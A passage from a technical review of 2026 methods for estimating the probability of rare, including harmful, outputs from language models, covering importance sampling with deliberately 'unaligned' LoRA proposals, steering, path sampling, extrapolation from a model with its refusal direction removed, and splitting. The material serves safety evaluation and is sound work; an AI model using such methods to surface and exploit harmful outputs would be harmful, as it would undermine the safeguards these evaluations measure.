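The 319 test events are 246 single tokens, 63 cutoffs on a profanity score and ten combinations of three tokens. The target models were GPT-2 Small, continuing "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and Gemma-2 2B, a chat model with about 2.6 billion parameters, answering "Tell me a story" in 10 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, mostly by adding up next-token probabilities along ordinary outputs. They mainly measured how many samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The table gives geometric means over ten tokens per row, all with μ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

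| Model and output length | Iterative Unalignment | Plain sampling | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 8.73 × 10⁷ | 250,000 |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 7.73 × 10⁷ | 300,000 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 9.24 × 10⁷ | 84,000 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 1.35 × 10⁸ | 93,000 |

These counts leave out training, which took 213 seconds on one A100 graphics processor for 10-token outputs from GPT-2 and 1,067 seconds for 50-token outputs. With training included, the method was about 1,750 times as efficient as plain sampling at 10 tokens, 1,660 times at 30 and 949 times at 50. The advantage stayed above 800-fold at every level of accuracy plotted. Over all 80 single-token tests with μ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median advantage was 5,670-fold.

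The average of 1,103 samples at 50 tokens hides some failures. Drawing that many samples takes about 28 seconds, so the total time should have been close to the 1,067 seconds spent on training, but the reported average is 2,235 seconds. For at least one of the ten tokens, the method must have needed hundreds of thousands of samples, or even millions.

With only 128 draws from the trained proposal, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 tokens with probability below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 of the truth, averaged over 60 tokens. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁸ from one of 10⁻⁵, which 128 plain samples could not do.

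### Where training does not pay

Much of the advantage comes from how badly plain sampling does on very rare events. The time it takes grows in proportion to 1/μ, while Iterative Unalignment mostly needs a fixed amount of training. Training a proposal for 10 tokens takes 213 seconds, enough time for GPT-2 to generate about 46,000 ordinary outputs. Plain sampling needs about 3/μ outputs to estimate μ within a factor of ten 95% of the time, so at that accuracy it is faster whenever μ is above roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵.

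All 63 profanity events are above that level. For the rarest of them on GPT-2, the trained proposal needed 64 samples and plain sampling needed 34,858, but drawing the 34,858 samples would have taken about 160 seconds, less than the training alone. Training would save time on some of these events only if the evaluator wanted more precision.

The same limit appears in the three-token events, which also proved harder. These events are either ordered, meaning the tokens must appear in a given order with gaps allowed, or unordered, meaning they can appear in any order.

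| Required tokens | Order | μ | Advantage in samples | Advantage with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the, was, and | fixed | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | fixed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.42 |
| the, was, connect | fixed | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
| the, was, and | any | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| the, was, people | any | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.09 |
| the, was, connect | any | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

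For the most common unordered event, training a proposal took about 150 times as much compute as plain sampling. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and a proposal that favors some orders undersamples the others. This is a mild form of the problem of multiple routes. The last event in the table needed 4,096 samples, compared with 1,152 for its ordered version. The hits could still read naturally, as in "Once upon a time, the village was fooling itself" for the tokens "the", "was" and "village".

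Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for tokens of similar rarity. Yang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may be the reason. The tests covered only two models, which differ in many ways, so they don't show whether model size also makes the weights harder to control.

### What happened to the cross-entropy method

Yang and colleagues first tried the classical form of CEM for estimation, which uses importance weights. In each of 300 rounds they drew 128 outputs, kept the 15% with the highest search signal, and adjusted the LoRA matrices to make those outputs more likely, weighting each one by its importance weight. They then drew 64,000 new outputs from the trained proposal. The last column gives the event rate that Iterative Unalignment reached for the same tokens.

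| Token | μ | Hits expected from the target model | Hits from weighted CEM | Increase | Event rate, Iterative Unalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 64 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 times | 17% |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1 | 8.8 times | 31% |

Of these small increases, only the one for "mere" is clearly more than noise. The unmodified target model would produce at least one "atten" in 52% of samples this large, and at least one "iminary" in 11%.

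Both methods used the same search signal but learned from it differently. CEM makes the best outputs it has drawn more likely. This works in the example with 20 coins because a draw with seven heads is closer to the event than one with four, and copying it produces more heads. But an output in which "iminary" was slightly more likely than usual still doesn't contain that token. The target model would be expected to write it 0.07 times in 38,400 training outputs, so CEM was almost always copying outputs without it. Iterative Unalignment directly raises the token's probability at every position, whether or not the model draws it.

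Dropping the importance weights led to the opposite failure. The model overfit to the selected outputs, so the proposal concentrated on them and the estimates were far too low. Weighted CEM did no better with steering vectors than with LoRA. The steered model never produced the token "ActionCode" (μ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ at 30 tokens) in 45,056 training outputs with activation steering or 98,304 with logit steering.

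The version that worked best searches over steering vectors without importance weights. Each round draws 128 random vectors around a central one, generates one output with each, keeps the 30% of vectors whose outputs score highest, and moves the center halfway to their average. This gave substantial gains over plain sampling for 10-token outputs at some levels of accuracy, but no measurable gain for 50-token outputs.

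Random drift in the vector may explain part of the difference. The logit version has one number for each of 50,257 tokens, and most of these tokens have nothing to do with the event. Averaging 38 selected vectors leaves random noise in every number, and this noise builds up from round to round. With the published settings, 20 rounds would shift each irrelevant logit by about 0.36 in a random direction, which could add as much as 0.13 per token to the variance of the log-weight. That is 1.3 over 10 tokens, which gives an ESS of about 27% of the draws, and 6.5 over 50 tokens, which gives an ESS of 0.15%.

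CEM may still suit some language model problems. Angell and colleagues used its objective to choose just three settings when they already had some harmful answers, and their estimates mostly agreed with plain sampling. CEM worked poorly when Yang and colleagues used it to fit hundreds of parameters or more from draws with few or no hits.

Xun and colleagues independently benchmarked two methods close to weighted CEM, GDC and KL-DPG, which other groups had developed for controlled text generation. Both train a model's weights on its own hits, weighted toward the target distribution. The 21 tasks use a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and simple features of its answers, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, with μ between 10⁻⁵ and 0.1. With about 500,000 model runs per task, KL-DPG failed to reach an event rate of 10% in 19 of 63 attempts, and GDC failed in two. Most failures among the earlier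 training methods were on tasks with μ below 10⁻⁴, where they found few hits to learn from. None of those methods clearly beat the simplest approach, collecting hits by plain sampling and fine-tuning on them. That approach takes 1/μ draws per example, so it is impractical when μ is 10⁻⁹.

### Activations, logits or weights

To test whether changing the weights was worthwhile, Yang and colleagues applied the same training procedure to two simpler kinds of steering. One adds a single trained vector to the activations after every layer and at every position, and the other adds a single trained vector to the logits.

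For 50-token outputs from GPT-2, changing the weights gave the largest gains and the lowest errors. The two trained vectors lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy increased. The same pattern appeared for profanity. On Gemma-2, the logit vector needed more samples than plain sampling at the stricter levels of accuracy, while changing the weights always needed fewer. The activation vector also lost its gains for 50-token outputs from GPT-2.

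A fixed logit vector pushes equally hard toward the token at every position, even after the token has appeared and in places where the target model would never use it. The ideal push depends on the prefix, and a change in the weights can learn that dependence. An activation vector is in between, since the vector is fixed but its effect on the logits varies with the context.

The search method mattered at least as much as the kind of steering. At 50 tokens, vectors chosen by CEM gave no measurable gain, and vectors of the same kind trained by following the search signal's gradient outperformed them. An evaluator who can only steer activations may still benefit from training the vector. The comparison depends on how well Yang and colleagues tuned each variant, and all three used the same penalty settings, which may not suit them equally.

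Xun and colleagues found that how well untrained activation steering works depends heavily on the behavior. They built the steering vectors as Angell and colleagues did and tested them on 108 combinations of prompt and behavior. Steering always reached an event rate of 10% for em dashes, profanity, repeated words and Chinese characters, but never for mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins or phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y", although both groups included common and rare cases. A high event rate also didn't guarantee realistic text. On one profanity prompt, 20% of the steered outputs counted as profane, but the examples in the paper are gibberish that the target model would almost never write.

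### How far the results carry

The search signals in these tests were nearly ideal. When the event is a single token, the signal is that token's log-probability. Nobody has an equally good signal for harmful answers. The log-probability of one chosen harmful sentence would be easy to compute, but it would favor one wording out of perhaps millions, and such low recall ruins the estimate. A signal for a compliant opening would cover more of the event but still miss harmful answers that begin like a refusal. Yang and colleagues proposed signals based on necessary conditions, such as the delete command, but did not test one on a realistic failure.

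Many of the rarest events involve odd strings in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as "RandomRedditor" and "externalToEVA", whose probabilities at 10 tokens are almost identical, at about 1.41 × 10⁻⁹. This similarity suggests that the tokens have no natural context and are about equally out of place everywhere. A proposal for such a token has to cover many continuations that contain it, but they may all need much the same steering. A harmful answer that requires a particular chain of choices could be much harder to cover, as the three-token events suggest.

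Outputs of 10 to 50 tokens are short. Yang and colleagues explain that they had to limit output length and model size because they measured the spread of estimates for hundreds of events. The single-token tests alone took 25 million model passes on batches of 128 outputs. The number of samples the method needed rose only from 349 at 10 tokens to 1,103 at 50, which is encouraging, but an agent's actions can run to thousands of tokens. The repeated estimates for each event came from a single trained proposal, so they show how much results vary between samples but not how often a new training run would lose a route.

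Yang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and a CEM specialist might have found better settings. Their results for weighted CEM with LoRA come from three tokens, with one training run per token. Their version ranked outputs by a signal that changed with the proposal, whereas classical CEM uses a fixed score. They also did not run the method of Angell and colleagues or learned twist functions, so there is no direct comparison for events with probability near 10⁻⁴, where examples of the event are available. PosteriorBench does not include Iterative Unalignment. Liu and colleagues discuss proposals of this kind, but they tested only activation steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo against their own method.

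## Other routes in 2026: path sampling, extrapolation and splitting

Iterative Unalignment and activation steering each use one altered model, which must cover every important route to the event, and correct for the alteration with weights that multiply over many tokens. Four other methods from 2026 avoid this combination. One pools samples from many steering strengths. Another measures the event rate in altered models and extrapolates it to the target model without weights. The other two break a rare event into a series of more common steps.

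### Path sampling at several strengths

Jake Dorman and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* in February 2026. Their method comes from statistical physics. It needs a score S(y) for complete outputs, and it samples from tilted versions of the target model,

p_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λS(y))/Z(λ),

where λ is the strength of the tilt and Z(λ) is an unknown constant. At λ = 0 this is the target model itself. Nobody can draw from p_λ token by token, because the score depends on the whole output. Dorman and colleagues therefore use transition path sampling, a Markov chain that keeps revising one output:

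1. Cut the current output at a random position and throw away the rest.
2. Let the target model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new output with probability min(1, exp(λΔS)), where ΔS is the change in score. Otherwise keep the old one and count it again.

For outputs of a fixed length, the token probabilities cancel out of step 3, so the rule depends only on the two scores. With λ = 1, the chain always accepts an ending that raises the score, and accepts an ending that lowers the score by 2 about 14% of the time.

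The next step is to convert the tilted samples into probabilities under the target model. Suppose plain sampling shows that a score of 4 has probability 10⁻³, and that a chain with λ = 2 produces scores of 4 and 6 equally often. The tilt favors a score of 6 by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so under the target model it must be 55 times rarer than a score of 4. Its probability is therefore about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) makes all such comparisons at once. It treats the pooled samples as draws from a mixture and gives each one the weight

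w(y) = 1/Σ α_k exp(λ_k S(y))/Z(λ_k),

where α_k is the share of the samples taken at strength λ_k. It finds the unknown constants by requiring every tilted distribution to sum to 1. Neighboring strengths have to produce overlapping scores, or the comparison between them rests on very few samples.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on an eight-million-parameter model of children's stories, which continued a fixed opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. They scored each output by its log-probability and by a readability index that rises with word and sentence length, so a high index is undesirable in a model that writes for children. For each score they ran ten strengths in each direction, raising the strength gradually so that every stage began close to its own distribution. This produced about eight million outputs but required roughly as many tokens as the 4.2 million plain samples in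 the comparison, because each step rewrites only half an output on average.

The pooled estimates reached probabilities orders of magnitude below those plain sampling could measure. Some samples got high readability scores by repeating the syllable "ru" dozens of times to form enormous words. An evaluator would be unlikely to think of such text, but the model gave it a surprisingly high probability.

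MBAR's estimates approach the correct values as the chains get longer, but a finite chain introduces bias because it may not have reached its intended distribution. It also adds variance because successive outputs share text and so carry less information than independent ones. Running longer chains reduces both the bias and the variance, while running more chains reduces only the variance. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly their full size, so they trust these only to the order of magnitude. They had no independent values to check the estimates against in the deepest tails.

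Yang and colleagues obtained such values by testing the method on five of their single-token events, with ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. The score was the average log-probability of the wanted token along the output, which also guides Iterative Unalignment. Ten chains went through strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Together with some plain samples, they produced 128,000 outputs per event.

| Token | μ | Event rate in the samples | Estimate |
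| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Iterative Unalignment's estimates for the same tokens were all within 36% of the reference. The path sampler found no hits for the three rarest tokens, although its chains can pass the usual convergence check, the Gelman–Rubin statistic. This statistic compares the differences between the chains' averages with the variation within each chain, so ten chains pass if they all explore the same region, even if the event never occurs there.

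The strengths were probably too low for this score. The tilt raised the event rate by a factor of only 1.7 for "mere" and about 6 for "atten". If a prefix makes the wanted token 150 times more probable at one of the ten positions, the average log-probability rises by 0.5, and even at λ = 1 the tilt weights that output only 1.6 times more heavily. Dorman and colleagues chose a different range of strengths for each score, while Yang and colleagues used one fixed schedule without tuning it. At these strengths, 128,000 outputs would rarely contain "iminary".

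Even with stronger tilting, the target model would still generate every new ending, so the chain would reach the event only when that model samples the wanted token. A favorable prefix can make the token more likely, but if its probability is still one in a million after the best prefix, a chain of this length will usually miss the event.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the model they want to test, such as an earlier stage of its training. In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed measuring how the event rate changes between the two versions. They compute the logits of both models before every token and mix them:

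mixed logits = β × (target model's logits) + (1 − β) × (less safe model's logits).

At β = 1 this is the target model. They tested Qwen 3 4B, using a less safe version with the refusal direction removed, and found that once the event rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as β rises. They first lower β from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, drawing ten outputs at each step, until at least half are harmful. They then raise β again, drawing up to 100 outputs per step, and stop when a step produces no harmful output. Finally, they extend the fitted line to β = 1.

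For example, suppose the rate is 40% at β = 0.50 and falls to a third of its previous value with each step of 0.05, reaching about 1.5% at β = 0.65. Extrapolating seven more steps gives an estimate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 1. This estimate uses a few hundred outputs, while plain sampling would need hundreds of thousands to see one or two hits.

We would expect a straight line if the whole answer depended on a single choice between two tokens, one that complies and one that refuses. Mixing the logits averages the two models' log-odds for that choice, so the log-odds change linearly with β, and for small probabilities they nearly equal the log-probability. Real answers involve many choices, so the line is an empirical finding that may not hold for other models or behaviors.

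The effect of an error in the slope grows with the distance to β = 1. If the rate in the example fell to a quarter of its previous value at each of the last seven steps, rather than a third, the estimate would be 7.5 times too high. If it only halved at each step, the estimate would be 17 times too low. More samples at the measured steps would not correct this bias, because the slope changes outside the measured range.

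The line also bends when there are several routes. Suppose routes A and B again have target probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁵, and a less safe model chooses A half the time and B once in a million. For simplicity, let the output be a single choice between A, B and a harmless answer. At small β, practically all the hits are A, and their rate extrapolates to 10⁻⁵. B becomes more common than A only at β ≈ 0.86, after which the total stays close to 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 100 outputs would almost never contain a hit, so the evaluator would fit the line to A alone and get an estimate ten times too low. If each route follows its own straight line, their sum can only bend upward, so the extrapolation is too low.

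Sampling noise also matters, because the few outputs at the last measured step strongly influence the slope. In the earlier example, the 100 outputs at β = 0.65 should contain one or two hits. If they contained three and the other steps matched their true rates, a line through the four steps would give an estimate about seven times too high. The stopping rule also biases the estimate upward. At β = 0.70 the true rate is 0.5%, so 39% of 100-output samples contain at least one hit. The evaluator keeps that step only when there is a hit, and so records a rate of at least 1%.

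Pernice and Aranguri reported that their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs on the classification task on which importance sampling did worse. The prompts were harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Qwen had refused in all of 100 tries. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a prompt with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries above a prompt with none. This ranking would not change if every estimate were ten times too low, so the result is little evidence that any particular estimate of μ is accurate.

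Choosing the less safe model more carefully may not recover the missing routes. That model's logit for one phrasing can be arbitrarily high, and a high enough logit leaves the alternatives with almost no probability at nearly every β. Training the model to fail more often could make this worse, since making a single phrasing more likely is an easy way to raise the failure rate.

One remedy is to cap how much the altered sampler q can raise any token's probability. The evaluator cuts off whatever exceeds c times the target model's probability and spreads it over tokens that are still below their caps. Multiplying the caps for all the tokens in an output gives a constant C such that q(y) ≤ C × p(y) for every output. Adding this up over the event gives q(E) ≤ Cμ, and therefore

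μ ≥ q(E)/C.

This lower bound needs no fitted line or importance weights. If the cap is 2 for each of the first ten tokens and the target model generates the rest, C is 1,024. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are then hits, the bound is about 10⁻⁵, with a relative standard error of 10%. If the sampler misses a route, the bound is looser but still valid. In the two-route example with C = 1,000, a sampler that produces only A can have an event rate of at most 1%, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁵ when μ is 10⁻⁴. Long outputs are difficult because a cap of 2 on each of 100 tokens makes C about 10³⁰.

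### Splitting in activation space

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a series of thresholds on a score s:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If half of the samples pass each threshold, 30 thresholds are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. After each threshold, the surviving samples have to be changed slightly so that some of them can pass the next one. This is awkward with text because tokens can't change by small amounts, although activations can.

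Parulekar and Liu built their method on this difference in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026. They estimate the quantity that Wu and Hilton studied, which is the probability that a random input gives a certain token the highest logit. The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations on ordinary inputs, just before the final normalization layer. Rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated, and fit a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to each component.
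2. Start with a collection of typical activations. Score each one by how far the wanted token's logit exceeds the highest of the others, which is negative until the event occurs.
3. Choose a threshold from the scores, discard the activations below it, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies by small random steps, with a pull toward typical activations. Reject any move that falls below the threshold.
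5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches zero, and multiply together the shares that passed.

If step 4 mixes perfectly, the estimate is unbiased for the fitted distribution, but it can still be wrong for the model because real activations may not follow that distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates, especially for hexadecimal strings, to the poor fit in the tails rather than slow mixing. Repeated runs on the same token differed little compared with the errors from one token to another, so most of the error is bias, which rerunning the method would not reveal.

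The sampled activations may also not correspond to any real text. If no input can produce the activations that lead to the event, its true probability is zero, but the method can still give a positive estimate. Fitting the distribution to real inputs keeps the samples near realistic activations but doesn't guarantee that any input produces them. When a sample does lead to the event, there is also no prompt for the evaluator to read or run through the model as a check. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on actual inputs.

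To compare methods without the fitted curve that Wu and Hilton needed, they designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For an estimate μ̂ it is

μ^(a−2) × ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, integrated from μ to μ̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and a sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With a = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0. With a = 2, the loss is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, which is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor.

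Splitting was tested on Wu and Hilton's benchmark of one-, two- and four-layer models. With the loss parameter a = 1.5, it beat the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD, the best of them, on the two-layer model. With a = 2, QLD did best, because its estimates tend to be too high and this loss penalizes high estimates less. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how bad a false alarm would be. The tests covered only single tokens, small models and inputs made of independent tokens, so they don't show how well splitting would work for a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

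### Splitting prefixes and keeping their weights

Weighted ensemble sampling applies splitting to text. Liu and colleagues brought it to language models in October 2026 from molecular simulation, where it dates back to 1996. The target model writes every token, so there is no steered model and no ratio of token probabilities. The evaluator changes only how many continuations each prefix receives:

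1. Start N outputs, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend every output to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens later. The weights don't change.
3. Sort the prefixes into bins, aiming to group those with similar chances of reaching the event.
4. Give each occupied bin the same number of places. Within a bin, fill the places by drawing prefixes with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
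5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last checkpoint, let the target model finish the outputs, and add up the weights of the hits.

The particle methods from guided decoding also copy promising prefixes, but they draw from all prefixes at once, so a group of unpromising ones can disappear. Here, every occupied bin keeps its total weight.

For example, a model might start 99% of its answers with "No" and 1% with "Yes". If the event occurs 1% of the time after "Yes" and never after "No", μ is 10⁻⁴. We start 1,000 outputs and use two bins, one for each opening.

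| | No | Yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefixes after the first token, on average | 990 | 10 |
| Total weight of the bin | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Prefixes after splitting and merging | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each | 0.00198 | 0.00002 |
| Expected hits | 0 | 5 |

The five hits add up to 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴, which is μ. With plain sampling, 1,000 outputs would contain 0.1 hits on average.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. This follows from tracking the sum of weight × g(prefix) over the whole collection, where g(prefix) is the chance that a prefix leads to the event. The sum starts at μ. It stays the same on average when the target model extends a prefix, and when prefixes are drawn within a bin in proportion to their weights. At the end, g is 1 for hits and 0 for misses, so the sum equals the estimate. The evaluator can even choose the bins after looking at the prefixes, as long as the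 choice uses nothing from later in the run.

The bins do affect the variance. Write π_b for the probability that the target model's prefix falls in bin b, and f_b for the share of the N places that the bin receives. Liu and colleagues show that for large N and fixed bins, the variance is σ²/N, with

σ² = U₀ + Σ (π_b²/f_b)(U_b + V_b),

where the sum runs over all bins at all intermediate checkpoints. U_b is the variance in g that comes from writing the next stretch of text, averaged over the prefixes in the bin, and U₀ is the same quantity for the first stretch. V_b is the variance of g among the prefixes in the bin, which is small if the bin groups similar prefixes. In their implementation the bins depend on the sampled prefixes, so the formula is only an approximation there.

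In the example, U₀ is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01², or about 10⁻⁶. The "Yes" bin adds (0.01²/0.5) × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and V_b is zero in both bins. This gives σ² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for plain sampling, so the method needs about 1/34 as many outputs for the same precision. With 1,000 outputs, its relative standard error is 54%, compared with 316% for plain sampling.

A typical run can still give too low an estimate. Suppose that answers starting with "No" also lead to the event, once in 10,000 times, perhaps after a long disclaimer. This doubles μ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The 500 "No" prefixes produce no hit in 95% of runs, and those runs give about half of μ. When a hit occurs, it adds 0.00198 to the estimate, about ten times μ. However, with M bins and equal places, no output can have a weight above M/N, which is M times its weight under plain sampling. Hesterberg's defensive mixture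 gives the same kind of guarantee.

### When early prefixes carry no sign of the event

Splitting depends on some prefixes being more likely than others to lead to the event. Suppose instead that g is exactly μ for every prefix until the last stretch of text. All the variance then comes from that stretch, and the formula becomes

σ² = μ(1 − μ) × Σ π_b²/f_b,

with the sum over the bins at the last checkpoint. This sum is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only if each bin receives places in proportion to its probability. The method therefore cannot beat plain sampling. With bins of 99% and 1% and equal places, the sum is 1.96, so it would need almost twice as many outputs. Copying a prefix gives the target model another attempt at the same tiny probability, which is all that plain sampling does. Only a method that changes the token probabilities themselves can help, as steering does. The odd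 GPT-2 strings in Yang and colleagues' tests may be close to this case.

A different problem arises when the prefixes differ but the evaluator gives them the same score. A harmfulness judge may do this with short prefixes, since they do not yet contain anything harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore group early prefixes by the model's activations, which may indicate where an answer is heading, and switch to the judge's score at a later checkpoint. They compared several ways of grouping on the toxic-story prompt they had also used to test activation steering (μ = 1.24 × 10⁻⁵), with the same number of samples.

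| Grouping of prefixes | Average estimate | Standard deviation of a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6μ |
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9μ |
| Layer 4 activations, then judge's score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6μ |

Random groups and the judge's score did worse than plain sampling, which has a standard deviation of 2.4μ. The best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Its average was within 4% of the reference, but this is partly luck, because an average of 40 runs with this much spread has a standard error of about 25%. For the same reason, the high averages in the other rows are not evidence of bias. The last row is also one of several combinations of layer and switching point tested, and another only matched plain sampling.

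On the three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were much closer to the references than those from activation steering or twisted sequential Monte Carlo. For illegal goods, for example, the average estimate was 0.31% and the reference was 0.25%. For the two more common events, the spread over the five runs was no smaller than plain sampling would give. The method took less time than methods that must first learn a proposal, but it has not yet shown the large savings that Iterative Unalignment achieved on rarer events.

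### Changing the definition of the event

The final collection of weighted outputs represents the target model's whole distribution, including the misses. An evaluator who later replaces the judge or lowers its cutoff can therefore add up the weights of the new hits to get an unbiased estimate for the new event, without sampling the model again. Liu and colleagues included their method in the reused-sample test that activation steering had failed. The original event in that test was a toxicity score of at least 5.

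| Cutoff | Reference μ | Weighted ensemble | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ |

The version shown here first groups prefixes by layer 4 activations, then switches to the judge's score. Like activation steering, the twisted sampler missed more than half of the probability at the lowest cutoff.

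Lowering the cutoff is a mild change, because somewhat toxic stories probably share many of their prefixes with very toxic ones. An unrelated event could fall among the prefixes that the method had merged. In the "Yes" and "No" example, an event that occurs only after "No" would have about half as many outputs as in plain sampling, and roughly twice the variance. With M bins, the variance could be up to M times higher if the event lies in a single bin that holds nearly all the probability. The reused estimate would still be unbiased, but the evaluator would do better to draw plain samples or start again with new bins for such an event.

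## Checking an estimate whose true value is unknown

A steered estimate is most useful when μ is unknown, but then nobody can check it directly. Researchers can still test a method on events whose probability they know from another calculation, and an evaluator can look for signs that an estimate of an unknown μ is unreliable.

### Events with a known probability

Yang and colleagues obtained reference values for their single-token events from ordinary outputs of the target model. Suppose the event is that token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position, so μ is the sum over positions of the probability that v first appears there. For any prefix without v, the probability that v comes next can be read off the model's next-token distribution. Each sampled output y therefore supplies the value

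F(y) = Σ p(v | prefix) × 1(v is not in the prefix),

where the sum runs over the L positions, and the average of F over the model's outputs is exactly μ.

Suppose a three-token output does not contain v, but the model gave v probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁹ at the three steps. Plain sampling would record zero, while the first-hit estimator records the sum of these probabilities, 8 × 10⁻⁹. Every output therefore provides information about every token in the vocabulary.

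With 1,024,000 outputs, the relative standard error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 (μ = 3.97 × 10⁻⁹) and 1.32% for the rarest event on Gemma-2 (μ = 1.08 × 10⁻⁹). Matching the Gemma-2 error by counting hits would take about 5 × 10¹² outputs. The method also works for events that require several tokens, but an output contributes only after all but one of them have appeared. When the required tokens were "the", "was" and "connect", 512,000 outputs gave relative errors of 7% for a fixed order and 9% for any order. These events had probabilities of a few in a million. The method was not available for the profanity events. The rarest of these on GPT-2 had about 44 hits in 512,000 outputs, which gives a relative error of 15%.

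Even these references could miss a prefix that makes the token likely, because they rely on plain samples of prefixes. Suppose the estimate for a token is 10⁻⁹, but one prefix that the model writes once in 10⁸ outputs makes the token 10% likely. That prefix adds another 10⁻⁹ to μ, but 99% of runs with a million outputs never include it. The standard error would still be small, so it would not reveal the omission. This error is probably more likely for word fragments than for other tokens, since a fragment becomes likely only after the rest of its word.

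### Scoring skewed estimates

When the true value μ is known, an estimator can be scored by running it many times and averaging the squared relative error, (μ̂/μ − 1)². Yang and colleagues argue that this score is misleading when estimates are skewed. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, while an estimate of 10μ adds 81 and one of 100μ adds 9,801. The expected score can therefore depend on overestimates too rare to appear in the test runs.

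The two-route example shows how far off the score can be. The proposal steered toward A returns a tenth of μ in 1,999 runs out of 2,000, and each of those runs scores 0.81. The remaining runs raise the true mean squared error to about 1,620, but 95% of tests with 100 runs would include none of them and give a score of 0.81. Plain sampling with the same 500 draws scores about 20, so the steered proposal would wrongly appear better. An estimator that always returned zero would also appear better, with a score of 1. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with the token "TheNitrome". Its estimates were among their worst, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet it showed the largest improvement over plain sampling by this score.

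They use the log error instead,

|log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|,

and report its 95th percentile over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of μ. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. In the two-route example, the steered proposal has a 95th-percentile log error of about 1, and plain sampling has an infinite one, since 95% of its runs find nothing. This describes a typical run fairly, but it ignores the one steered run in 2,000 that is 1,800 times too high.

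*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that squared log error is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do not always get the best average score by reporting the value they expect. Someone who thinks that μ is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴ expects it to be about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and needs that figure to predict the number of incidents, but would score best on average by reporting 10⁻⁵.

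### Checks based on the sampled weights

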